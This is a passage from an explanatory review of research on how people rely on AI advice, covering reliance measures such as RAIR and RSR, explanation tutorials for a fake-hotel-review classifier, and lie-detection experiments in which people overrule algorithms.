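Schemmer and colleagues calculate two rates from these disagreements. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often the person switched to the right answer when her first answer was wrong and the machine's advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often she kept her first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

Here is an invented example. A moderator judges 100 reviews with a program that is right about 80 of them:

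| First answer | Machine's advice | Final answer | What happened | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | They agreed | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | She switched, correctly | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She held out, mistakenly | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | She held out, correctly | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She switched, mistakenly | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | They agreed | 8 |

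Her RAIR is 21 out of 35, or 60%, and her RSR is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Switching to the program's answer gained her 21 correct answers and lost her 3, so she went from 57 right on her own to 75 with advice. She still scored below the program's 80, because she kept her own answer against its advice correctly 9 times and mistakenly 14 times. This follows the rule for overruling, and Schemmer and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for complementary performance from RAIR and RSR.

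Her final answers matched the program's in 77 reviews. In 53 of those, she had agreed with it before seeing its advice, so the program changed her mind only 24 times. She ended up with the program's wrong answer in 11 of 20 cases, but she gave up a correct answer in only 3 of those 11.

Neither measure means much by itself, since a person can get an RSR of 100% by never changing an answer, or a RAIR of 100% by always switching. Discrimination depends on whether a person switches more readily towards right advice than towards wrong advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which evaluates ways of improving people's reliance on language models, combines the two measures in a ratio, RAIR divided by (1 − RSR). A person who switches regardless of the quality of the advice scores 1. The moderator scores 0.60 / 0.25, or 2.4.

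The combined ratio is useful because help can raise one measure while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who got explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who got feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who got no explanation, so reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look successful.

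### The measures applied to hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on the hotel reviews. They recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 199. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with the label from an 86% accurate classifier much like Lai and Tan's. Half the participants also saw signed highlights. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was right on exactly half of them, to give participants plenty of wrong advice to reject.

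Among people who saw only the label, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. With highlights, RAIR rose to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). RSR fell to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced underreliance without simply making people follow the AI more. They reason that if people had simply followed it more, RSR would have fallen significantly.

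That last step is weak, because the experiment could not detect a small fall in RSR and the data are compatible with a real drop of several points. It is better to compare the two kinds of switching. With highlights, people switched towards right advice 9.3 points more often and towards wrong advice 2.4 points more often. This hints that highlights helped people tell right advice from wrong, but by a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference between the two increases is only slightly larger than its standard error.

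The group without highlights mostly kept their first answers, whatever the machine advised. They switched towards right advice 29.6% of the time and towards wrong advice 28.1% of the time, a ratio of 1.05. Schemmer and colleagues also describe this group as able to recognise wrong advice, based on its 71.9% RSR, but the similar switching rates contradict this.

Final accuracy did not differ significantly: it was 53.9% without highlights and 56.3% with them. The change from first to final answer did differ significantly. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points without highlights and rose by 2.5 points with them, although the group with highlights happened to start lower. So when the advice was right half the time, highlights improved accuracy by a few points at most. This is broadly what the formula predicts for help that mainly makes people follow advice more often. The result is also consistent with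 some real benefit from highlights that show which answer each word supports, which Lai and Tan's did not.

Trust had a clearer effect. Participants who trusted the machine more were more likely to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong (higher RAIR, lower RSR). The highlights did not raise trust.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from AI that combines several kinds of input, and its result was closer to that of the 2019 heatmap. Explanations improved the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against taking the improvement as a sign that people got better at telling the two apart. In one analysis, people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them.

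### The lack of an agreed measure

Studies that seem to disagree about explanations may have measured different things. Raees and Papangelis reviewed the 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found three ways of classifying people's answers, with no consensus on which to use. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Another ten used RAIR and RSR or close relatives. The remaining two used a scheme that classifies the machine's influence on the person as beneficial or detrimental.

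The traditional view counts a case as overreliance whenever the advice and the final answer are both wrong, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. By this standard, the invented moderator overrelied on 11 of 20 wrong answers, or 55%. By the standard of Schemmer and colleagues, the same behaviour counts as overreliance in 3 of 12 cases, or 25%. The third scheme calls it "beneficial over-reliance" when a person drops a wrong answer for the machine's right one, whereas the other two views would call that reliance appropriate or correct.

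Most studies report several measures. Of the 22, 16 reported plain accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 RAIR and 9 RSR. Eight reported underreliance, eight the agreement fraction (another name for the following rate) and eight the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the machine's answer. For the moderator, it is 24 out of 47, or 51%. Raees and Papangelis object that neither fraction shows whether the person was right to agree or switch, and they excluded studies that had no measure of this.

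The review also counted seven studies in which methods for improving reliance had positive effects, five in which they had negative effects and six with no explicit effect. Because the studies used such different measures, we can't conclude much from these counts. A method that makes people follow a good machine more often will look like a success if the measure is accuracy and a failure if the measure is overreliance.

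Recording a first answer has drawbacks too. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that committing to an answer before seeing the machine's advice anchored their participants, and that this partly explains the low RAIR. They suggest estimating the first answer instead, using a model of how people judge the same cases unaided. The measures also need a lot of data. If a participant sees eight wrong labels and is right a little over half the time on her own, only four or five cases count towards her RSR.

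## Teaching people the machine's patterns before they judge

Participants in Lai and Tan's experiment got help while they were judging, so they had to work out what the blue words meant and decide about the review at the same time. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried teaching people beforehand. Their participants first studied what the classifier had learned about fake reviews and then judged new reviews, in some conditions without help.

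The word "Chicago" in the title shows why people might need teaching. It is a strong sign of an invented review, which is puzzling to someone who just sees it highlighted, since every hotel in the collection is in Chicago. According to the researchers, people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city, whereas real guests mention specific places. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a similar classifier on the same reviews and found that the words pointing towards "genuine" included "street", "river" and "Michigan", which fits this explanation.

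Lai and colleagues distinguish models that learn to emulate people from models that discover new patterns. A program trained to recognise objects in photographs that people have labelled emulates people, who have little to learn from it. In the hotel task, the labels come from how each review was actually written, so the program can discover patterns that nobody had noticed. If people could learn those patterns, they would become more accurate by reasoning better, and the tradeoff between accuracy and independence would ease.

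### What the tutorials contained

One tutorial was a list of six guidelines that the researchers took from earlier papers on fake reviews. According to the list, deceptive reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and contain more superlatives, while genuine reviews are more specific about space, with words such as "small" and "bathroom". Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the list.

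The other tutorials used ten example reviews from the training material. Participants guessed whether each review was genuine, then saw the correct answer, the classifier's answer and the ten words with the largest weights. Those words had signed highlights, with red for "deceptive", green for "genuine" and darker shades for larger weights.

For one group, the program picked the ten examples at random. For another, it used SP-LIME, an existing method that looks for examples covering as many important words as possible. It first gives each word j an overall importance:

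Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the importance of word j in review i, or zero if the word is not among the ten highlighted in that review. The goal is to choose the ten reviews whose highlighted words have the largest total importance, counting each word only once. A second review that highlights "my" adds nothing for that word, so reviews that highlight different words are more likely to be chosen. Checking every set of ten would take far too long, so the program adds one review at a time, always the one that raises the total most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total.

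Lai and colleagues also devised a rule based on spaced repetition, the finding that people remember material better when they meet it again after a gap. The rule counts a word's importance only if its first and last highlighted appearances are at least three places apart in the sequence. "Chicago" would count if it came up in the second and fifth examples, but not if it came up only in the second and fourth. A fifth tutorial combined these examples with the guidelines, which participants saw for 15 seconds before the examples and again afterwards.

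### Judging without help

The first experiment had 480 participants from Mechanical Turk, 80 in each of six groups. After the tutorial, if they had one, they judged 20 new reviews with nothing on the screen but the text. Lai's thesis gives the exact results:

| Tutorial | Accuracy | Found it useful | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – | 10.0 min |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% | 14.5 min |
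| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% | 17.9 min |
| SP-LIME examples | 57.8% | 72.5% | 18.1 min |
| Spaced-repetition examples | 57.9% | 65.0% | 19.4 min |
| Spaced repetition and guidelines | 59.2% | 90.0% | 18.6 min |

Only the random examples (p = 0.007) and the guidelines (p = 0.018) significantly beat having no tutorial. The combined tutorial fell short of significance (p = 0.10), and the tutorials did not differ significantly from one another. The results supported none of the researchers' predictions, which were that examples would beat guidelines, that selected examples would beat random ones and that the combination would do best. Selected examples may have done no better than random ones because the most informative words are so common that almost any ten reviews will contain them.

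People's opinions of the tutorials were a poor guide to how well they worked. Accuracy was highest with the random examples, which people rated lowest. An employer who went by staff preference would choose the combined tutorial, although there is no evidence that it works better than a page of rules, which takes four minutes less.

The gain of three to six points is small, but it is evidence of independent judgement, at least a few minutes after the lesson, because participants had no machine to follow. Even the best tutorial closed only about a fifth of the gap between participants and the classifier, which scored 86.3%.

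Lai and colleagues suspect that people could not remember so many patterns after a short lesson, but forgetting is probably not the whole explanation. Qu and colleagues gave four language models a list of nine patterns that distinguish fake reviews from genuine ones. Although the list was available for every review, the models' accuracy rose by only two to five percentage points, to between 60% and 70%. A simple classifier based on word counts did much better. It adds up small weights for a great many words, and a short list of patterns can capture only part of that information.

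### Live help after the tutorial

In the second experiment, another 480 people took the combined tutorial and then judged reviews with one of six levels of live help. The unsigned highlights marked the same words as the signed ones, but in shades of blue. The last two columns apply only to the groups that saw the machine's label.

| Help while judging | Accuracy | Right labels followed | Wrong labels followed |
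|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | – | – |
| Unsigned highlights | 57.8% | – | – |
| Signed highlights | 70.7% | – | – |
| Signed highlights and label | 72.3% | 77.5% | 61.1% |
| The same, with guidelines | 70.5% | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| The same, with guidelines and "86%" statement | 74.0% | 80.7% | 70.5% |

People did much better with signed highlights than with unsigned highlights or no help (p < 0.001). Adding the label, the guidelines or the accuracy statement brought no further significant improvement. The extra help may still have been useful, because the data are also consistent with a true difference of several points between the conditions that scored 70.7% and 74.0%.

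Lai and colleagues argue that, after a tutorial, people can do about as well with signed highlights alone as with the label, and so retain "a higher level of human agency". They don't claim that tutorials improve the best performance people can reach, because their best group did no better than the best group of 2019, which had only three practice reviews.

They also found some hope for complementary performance. Of the 320 people who saw signed highlights, with or without other help, 26 (8.1%) scored higher than the classifier on their own 20 reviews, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. But with only 20 reviews each, most of the 26 may have been lucky. By a rough calculation, someone who followed right and wrong labels at the rates in the table would outscore the classifier by chance about 5% or 6% of the time.

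### Simple and complex models as sources of explanations

The third experiment compared the linear classifier with BERT, a neural network that was more accurate on the test reviews (90.9% against 86.3%). Another 480 people saw highlighted words but no label, and half of them first took the spaced-repetition tutorial built from the same model's explanations.

For the linear classifier, the researchers again highlighted the words with the largest weights. BERT has no such list of weights, so they used two substitutes. The first was attention, a set of internal values that indicate how strongly the network draws on each word. These values are never negative, so the highlights were unsigned. The second was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to approximate BERT's behaviour on a given review and produces signed highlights.

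| Source of the highlights | Accuracy without tutorial | Accuracy with tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, signed | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT with LIME, signed | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| BERT with attention, unsigned | 54.1% | 58.2% |

People did best with explanations from the less accurate model, a linear classifier. People shown its highlights scored 4.9 points higher than people shown LIME highlights when neither group had a tutorial, and 7.9 points higher when both did. The comparison with attention highlights is less fair, because those lacked signs as well as coming from a different model. Tutorials helped with all three kinds of highlights.

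One plausible reason is that the linear classifier relies on a narrower range of important words, so the ones in the tutorial are more likely to turn up again. Another is that its highlights show part of the actual calculation, whereas LIME's are an approximation and may point the wrong way more often. Either way, the most accurate model is not necessarily the best one to learn from. A site that let the machine decide alone would choose BERT, but one that showed its moderators only highlighted words would do better with the linear classifier. The experiment does not show which model would be better if people also saw the model's label.

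### Whether signed highlights preserve agency

The claim about agency has the same weakness as the 2019 claim. Lai and colleagues assumed that signed highlights influence people less than a label does, but did not measure how people reached their answers.

In their own example, a gushing review thanks the hotel for making Chicago "a wonderful stay" and promises to come back. Seven of its highlighted words are red ("ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will") and three are green ("on", "that" and "very"). A reader can get the classifier's answer, "deceptive", by counting colours without thinking about the review. Counting should often work, because the colours show the ten largest weights. Lai and Tan had avoided signed highlights for this reason.

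Several results suggest that people did something like this. Showing the label on top of the signed highlights raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, as one would expect if the colours had already given most of it away. The failure of the unsigned highlights is more telling. Participants who had learned from the tutorial which way each word points could have supplied the missing colours from memory, but they scored no better than people with no highlights. (The switch from red and green to blue may also have confused them.)

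Combining the tutorial with the colours also raised scores by more than the sum of their separate gains. People who had neither scored 54.6%. Those who had only the spaced-repetition tutorial scored 57.9%, a gain of 3.3 points, and those who had only the signed highlights scored 64.1%, a gain of 9.5. Those who had both scored 72.8%, a gain of 18.2. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but it suggests that the tutorial mainly taught people how to use the colours. They may have come to understand the patterns better, but they had also seen ten examples in which the classifier was always right, which may have taught them to trust the dominant colour.

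However, most participants can't have been consistently recovering the classifier's answer and accepting it, because anyone who always did so would have scored about 86%. In the second experiment, people with signed highlights alone spent 6.9 minutes on the 20 reviews, about as long as people with no help (7.0 minutes) and longer than those who also saw the label (6.0). This suggests they were reading the reviews rather than counting highlights. But in the third experiment, people with signed highlights took 6.1 minutes if they had done the tutorial and 9.7 if they hadn't, so the timings are inconclusive.

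Participants also seem to have been better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Those who saw signed highlights and the label followed right labels 16.4 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 5.3 points for the label and heatmap in 2019. They were 1.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong label as a right one, but they would have needed to be 6.3 times as likely to beat this classifier. Some may have noticed that the machine's reasons did not fit the review. Others may just have distrusted a label when the colours were evenly mixed, which would help if the classifier makes most of its mistakes in close cases. When the guidelines and the accuracy statement were added, the 16.4-point gap shrank to 10.2 points, mainly because people accepted more wrong labels.

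*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) hypothesises that people are more likely to agree with a model in this way when they lack the intuition to judge whether it is right. For example, a reader who has no idea why "my" should count against a review cannot check whether the red colouring is correct.

An experiment could test whether people count the coloured words or reason about the review. After the same tutorial, one group would see ordinary signed highlights. A second would see the same red and green marks with every word of the review blacked out. A third would see the full review with five red and five green words, all equally dark, so that counting would not help but the colours would still show each word's direction. The classifier should be wrong about many of the reviews.

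If people mostly count the cues, the second group should do about as well as the first, and the third should fall back to about 60%. If they mostly reason about the review, the second group should do much worse than the first, and the third should keep much of its advantage. Even careful readers in the third group would lose some accuracy, because the balance of the cues is itself evidence.

A cheaper first step would be to reanalyse the existing answers. Lai reports following rates only for the groups that saw a label, but one could calculate how often people with signed highlights alone chose the answer favoured by most of the colours, and whether they did so less often when it was wrong. (Other designs hold back the machine's answer more completely, by delaying it or never showing it.)

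### Memorised words and missing reasons

Before the large experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering graduate students take a tutorial and then judge 20 reviews while thinking aloud. All eight who had seen the guidelines remembered a couple of the rules and applied them. Of the 12 who had seen selected examples, seven relied on memorised words or simple pattern-matching. One reasoned, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive", and could not "find a rhyme or reason" for the words.

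All 12 participants were confused about why the program had marked particular words, and they made up reasons to help themselves remember. Some of these reasons were good. One student who had not seen the guidelines noticed that a review "didn't have anything specific to offer", which is close to one of the rules. Another participant judged reviews by length, reasoning that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines. The tutorial gave them no way to check which of their theories were true.

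More examples may not solve this. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested ways of explaining puzzling words in an easier task, judging whether a text is positive or negative. The word "problems" probably predicts positive sentiment because it appears in the phrase "no problems". When participants could look at training examples containing such a word, they spent significantly longer on each question but did not judge more of them correctly.

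Qu and colleagues tried supplying the reasons directly. They gave language models 30 words that reliably predict genuine or fake hotel reviews and asked what writing habits might explain them. One of the nine resulting patterns is that fake reviews tend to name places and brands prominently. In a study of 220 people, those shown such patterns were significantly better at spotting fakes without help than those shown only the words. Eight people interviewed in a separate study said the patterns gave a reason for the classifier's answers. Most accepted some patterns and rejected others. That sounds like independent judgement, although eight interviews can't show whether they rejected the right ones.

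The reasons given for these patterns are conjectures. Lai and colleagues think fake reviewers write "Chicago" because they can't name anything more specific. Qu and colleagues think they are promoting the hotel by repeating its full name, which often includes the city. Both explanations are plausible, and a language model could produce several more.

Some conjectures can be tested on new cases. Qu and colleagues trained a classifier on the Chicago reviews and tried it on reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. It was right 74.0% of the time using single words alone, 71.7% using measures of the nine patterns alone, and 77.9% using both. City names were among the strongest signs of a fake in those cities too. Someone who had learned that fake reviewers like to name the hotel's city would know to look for "New York" in a review of a New York hotel. Memorising "Chicago" would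 not help there, and a genuine guest might well mention Chicago as a comparison.

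## Lie detection experiments in which people overrule the machine

People who judged hotel reviews became more accurate mostly by deferring to a classifier. But when the task is to decide whether someone is telling the truth about their own life, people often stick with their own answer after seeing the machine's, and miss out on most of the accuracy they could have gained.

### Why people hesitate to call someone a liar

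*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reviews decades of research in which untrained people did no better than chance at telling lies from truths. Professional experience, such as police work, made no significant difference. People also call most statements true, a tendency psychologists call the truth bias, so they recognise truths more often than lies.

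Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine published in 2014, explains the bias as a habit that usually works, because most of what people say is honest and a few prolific liars tell many of the lies. Listeners believe what they hear until something makes them suspicious, such as a contradiction, a hidden motive or a warning from someone else. Someone who has only a short text to judge lacks both evidence and a confession, which Markowitz and Levine (2026) describe in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* as the two best ways to detect a lie.

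von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, add a second reason, the social cost of accusing someone. A false accusation hurts the accused, whom others may come to see as a liar, and it can hurt the accuser, who has to answer for it. Someone who has doubts may therefore keep them to herself. An algorithm might change this by letting the accuser shift some of the responsibility onto it.

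Both accounts predict few accusations. In truth-default theory, this is because the judge believes the statement, while in the social-cost account she may disbelieve it without saying so. The accounts also differ on how she would react when a machine predicts "lie". The prediction is a warning from a third party, so truth-default theory gives no obvious reason to ignore it. In the social-cost account, a judge who is afraid of accusing an honest person still has a reason to hesitate.

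### Statements about next week's plans

Border and airport officers have little time to judge what each traveller intends to do. With such settings in mind, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, asked people online to describe their most important activity outside work in the next seven days. Some described a real plan. Others received someone else's plan that did not apply to them and wrote about it as if it were their own.

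This produced 1,640 usable statements. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of them, using counts of words in 93 categories, and it correctly classified 69% of the statements they had held back.

The researchers hoped people would notice signs of lying that a word-counting program would miss. In their example, a traveller to London says she will take the Tube from Stansted Airport. A human reader might find this suspicious because the Tube does not reach Stansted.

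Another 586 people judged the held-back statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). For one group, the slider started at 50. A second group started at the machine's estimate and could move the slider anywhere. A third group also started at the machine's estimate but could move the slider by at most 10 points. Kleinberg and Verschuere averaged the ratings of about three judges for each statement.

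The last column of the table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen lie is rated as more deceptive than a randomly chosen true statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truths believed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% | 0.52 |
| People free to overrule the machine | 51% | 25% | 76% | 0.49 |
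| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% | 0.74 |
| Machine alone | 69% | 76% | 60% | 0.75 |

The machine's estimate made practically no difference to people who could overrule it freely. Their verdicts matched the machine's for 46.8% of statements, compared with 47.1% for people who had never seen its estimate. The published counts imply that those free to overrule the machine followed about 47% of its right answers and 46% of its wrong ones, so they were about as likely to overrule it when it was right as when it was wrong. Beating a 69% accurate machine requires overruling its wrong answers at more than 2.2 times the rate of its right ones.

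People did not help where the machine was unsure, either. On the 180 statements that the machine rated between 40 and 60, the machine alone was 62% accurate, and people who could overrule it were 55% accurate. Kleinberg and Verschuere concluded that human judgement added nothing meaningful, both in this preprint and in the journal version, *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021). They acknowledge that the judges may have lacked the context to notice anything odd, since every writer described a different plan.

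Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest that the truth bias explains the loss of accuracy. It explains which mistakes people made, but it can't be the whole explanation. If judges had shifted every rating towards "truthful" by the same amount, lies would still have been rated more deceptive than truths as often as before, and the AUC would have stayed near 0.75. It fell to 0.49, so the judges must have discarded the machine's ordering of the statements and replaced it with one no better than chance.

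The researchers also report that people with full control moved lies towards "truthful" almost twice as far as they moved truths. Lies usually started further from that end of the slider, because the machine had rated them as more deceptive, so anyone who ignored the starting point would have had to move them further. The difference therefore need not reflect a special reluctance to accuse liars.

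The group with the 10-point limit believed about as many truthful statements as the people with full control did, but caught 60% of the lies instead of 25%. If the aim is to protect honest people, requiring a higher score from the machine before accusing anyone is better than letting people overrule it case by case.

### Judges who asked for the prediction and judges who simply saw it

von Schenk and colleagues gave the accused something to lose. They asked people to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the weekend, and paid a writer £2 if a later participant believed the false one. They then trained a BERT model on the statements. It was 66.9% accurate, but it was much better at recognising lies (80.8%) than truths (52.9%).

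Next, 2,040 judges each read one statement and decided whether it was true. They earned 50p for a correct answer. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups of 510. One group judged without the algorithm, and another always saw its prediction. A third could buy the prediction for 5p. The fourth received the same offer, but anyone who accepted it got a refund and no prediction.

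| Judges | Accuracy | Share of statements called lies |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 46.5% | 19.2% |
| Prediction shown to everyone | 56.5% | 30.4% |
| Prediction on offer, asked for it | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Prediction on offer, did not ask | 47.4% | 19.7% |
| *Algorithm alone* | *66.9%* | *63.9%* |

Without the algorithm, judges called only 19% of the statements lies, although they knew that half of them were. Judges who were automatically shown the prediction were more accurate, but they accepted 87.0% of the "truth" predictions and only 40.2% of the "lie" predictions. By the published figures, "truth" predictions were right about 73% of the time and "lie" predictions 63%, which would have justified some difference in acceptance, but the judges had no way of knowing this.

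Of the participants offered the prediction, 31% paid for it, and they accepted 94.4% of "truth" predictions and 84.9% of "lie" predictions. Their accuracy was 58.1%, which is lower than expected for people who so often follow a 66.9% accurate algorithm, but there were only 160 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

These judges may already have been more inclined to accuse people. In the group with the refund, those who asked for a prediction and did not get one called 28.1% of statements lies, compared with 20.8% among those who did not ask, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). That inclination can therefore explain at most a small part of the 58.1% accusation rate.

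The judges who asked for the prediction chose to do so, and they may be the kind of people who would have followed it anyway, so the results don't show that asking for advice makes people commit to it. Suppose 31% of the judges who were shown the prediction automatically behaved like those who asked, and the rest made accusations 19.7% of the time whatever the prediction was. The whole group would then have made accusations after about 40% of "lie" predictions and 15% of "truth" predictions. The actual rates were close to this, at 40.2% and 13.0%, so self-selection could explain the results without any effect of asking.

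von Schenk and colleagues make a similar calculation and infer that people who would not have asked ignored the prediction completely. The accuracy figures fit this less well. If it were true, showing the prediction to everyone should have produced about the same accuracy as offering it for sale. Accuracy was 56.5% when everyone saw the prediction and 50.8% when it was on offer, counting those who asked and those who didn't. A gap of that size could be chance, but it leaves room for some influence on the uninterested majority.

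Accuracy also counts a missed lie and a false accusation as equally bad. Per 100 judgements, people without the algorithm made about 8 correct accusations and 11 false ones, while people who automatically saw its prediction made about 18 and 12. The algorithm alone would have made 40 correct accusations and 24 false ones. The judges who resisted it lost accuracy, but they falsely accused about half as many honest writers as it would have.

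As with fake reviews, false accusations become more common when lies are rare. If 5 statements in 100 were lies, this algorithm would be right about 54% of the time and would accuse about 45 honest people for every 4 liars it caught. Someone who believed every statement would be right 95% of the time. The truth bias looks like a serious weakness in these experiments partly because the researchers made half of the statements false.

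### Flags on videos of game-show contestants

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) studies contestants on the British television show *Golden Balls*. At the end of the show, two contestants talk, then each secretly chooses "split" or "steal". If both split, they share a prize that averaged over £13,000. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Nearly all contestants promise to split, but 46% of the 430 in the study stole.

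People who watched these conversations predicted the choice correctly 53.5% of the time. An algorithm that used facial expressions, voice, words, age, gender and the size of the prize was right 65.6% of the time. Telling participants the correct answer after each guess did not make them more accurate.

In a second experiment, 597 people each watched 20 videos and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. Two groups saw flags on four of the videos, two for "very likely to steal" and two for "very likely to split". Three of every four flags were right, but participants did not know this. One group saw the flag before the video. The other group watched the video, thought about a guess, and then saw the flag on the screen where they entered their answer. The first column of the table gives results for the same videos without flags.

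| | No flags | Flags before the video | Flags after the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all videos | 54.4% | 59.2% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy, "steal" flags | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Accuracy, "split" flags | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| AUC, flagged videos | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Flags influenced people more when they appeared before the video than after it. Without flags, people rated the contestants the algorithm predicted would steal as six percentage points more likely to steal than those it predicted would split. The gap grew to 16 points when flags appeared after the video and 38 points when they appeared before it.

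The overall accuracy of 59.2% slightly overstates the benefit of early flags. The group that received them was also three points more accurate than the control group on videos without flags, but this was probably luck, because the group was already ahead before it saw its first flag. It still improved substantially on flagged videos, but was right on only about 64% of them, while copying the flags would have given 75%.

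Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the effect of timing to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Someone who has seen a "steal" flag may watch for shifty behaviour, while someone who has already settled on "split" may doubt the flag. Participants' own accounts are consistent with this, as 71% of those who saw flags first said they had trusted the algorithm or combined it with their own view, compared with 35% of the other group. Both groups spent about the same time on each video, so early flags don't seem to have worked by saving people effort.

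The early group's extra accuracy may not reflect better judgement. If people looked for signs that a flag was right, wrong flags would also have shaped what they saw.

### Accurate models and confident predictions

The earlier judges may have overruled the machine because they did not know how accurate it was. Loconte and colleagues tested this by telling participants a model's accuracy and its confidence in each judgement. The 373 people in the final sample each judged ten statements about personal experiences, such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work.

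The model was fictitious. The researchers made up its predictions to be right either 89% or 54% of the time, and gave each participant one version. Each prediction appeared as a point on a scale from "deceptive" to "truthful", with more confident predictions further from the middle. Participants answered on an identical scale.

With the 89% accurate model, participants achieved an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the model alone. With the 54% accurate one, they achieved 0.57 and the model 0.54, which is not a significant difference. People clearly made use of the better model, but they also gave up a large part of its advantage. (No group worked without a model, so the experiment does not show how much either one helped.)

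Loconte and colleagues found that people's answers were generally further from an accurate model's predictions when the model was more confident, especially when it confidently predicted a lie. They had expected the opposite, and they interpret the result as an aversion to high confidence.

This conclusion is doubtful because they measured the distance between the model's position on the scale and the person's. A participant who ignores the model and always answers 60 on a scale from 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth) would be 15 points from a hesitant accusation at 45 and 55 points from a very confident one at 5. The distance grows with the model's confidence, although she gave no weight to either prediction.

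A better measure would be how often people's answers fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the model's prediction at each level of confidence. There is also a hint that the model's confidence did persuade people. When the researchers ignored the direction of the difference, the answers of people who had the accurate model were about equally far from its confident and hesitant predictions, so those answers must have moved further when the model was more confident.

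The difference between how people responded to accusations and to predictions of truth is better established. On average, their answers were 19.4 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than the accusations, but only 5.3 points further from it than the predictions of truth. The predictions were spread evenly across the confidence levels, so the average answer can be estimated at about 44 after an accusation and 70 after a prediction of truth. Accusations moved people's answers to roughly the middle of the scale and seldom much further.

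Disregarding the model's confidence wasn't necessarily a mistake either. The researchers assigned confidence at random, so very confident predictions were right no more often than less confident ones. A real detector's confidence would normally provide some information, so ignoring it would do more harm.

### Why the results differ from the hotel reviews

Part of the difference comes from the machines' accuracy. Following the machine one percentage point more often raises people's accuracy by about three quarters of a point with the hotel classifier, but by only about a third of a point with a 67% accurate lie detector. The same willingness to follow therefore looks much less successful in lie detection.

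Some of the lie-detection judges did rather well relative to the gain that was possible. Those who automatically saw the prediction of von Schenk and colleagues' algorithm gained 10 of the 20 points that separated unaided accuracy from the algorithm's. Hotel participants who saw only a label gained 11 of a possible 36. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, the extreme case, people gained almost nothing. The experiment's design may be partly responsible, because the machine's estimate was between 40 and 60 for more than half of the statements, and a slider that starts at 54 is much easier to ignore than the word "deceptive".

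**The accused person.** None of these experiments tested whether people overrule the machine to avoid harming someone. The reluctance to accept "lie" predictions fits that explanation, but other results don't. Kleinberg and Verschuere describe no penalty for the writers, and their unaided judges still called only about 23% of statements lies, close to the 19% in the experiment where an accusation could cost the writer money. Feelings of guilt also did not predict who asked for von Schenk and colleagues' algorithm. (This is weak evidence, since a person who dreads making a false accusation might ask for help for that very reason.)

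In the game show experiment, by contrast, the published error rates imply that people predicted "steal" about 43% of the time, close to the true 46%. They also reacted more strongly to flags for stealing than to flags for splitting. This fits the social-cost account, because the show had ended years earlier and no prediction could hurt a contestant. It also fits truth-default theory, because contestants had thousands of pounds to gain by lying. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people judge the same statements with the same machine and vary only whether an accusation costs the writer money.

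**Overconfidence.** Researchers measured overconfidence but did not manipulate it. In Loconte and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they were better than the model tended to give answers further from its predictions (a correlation of 0.34). Even those given the 89% accurate model rated themselves slightly above it on average. However, participants gave these ratings after the task, so those who had often overruled the model may have rated themselves higher to justify doing so.

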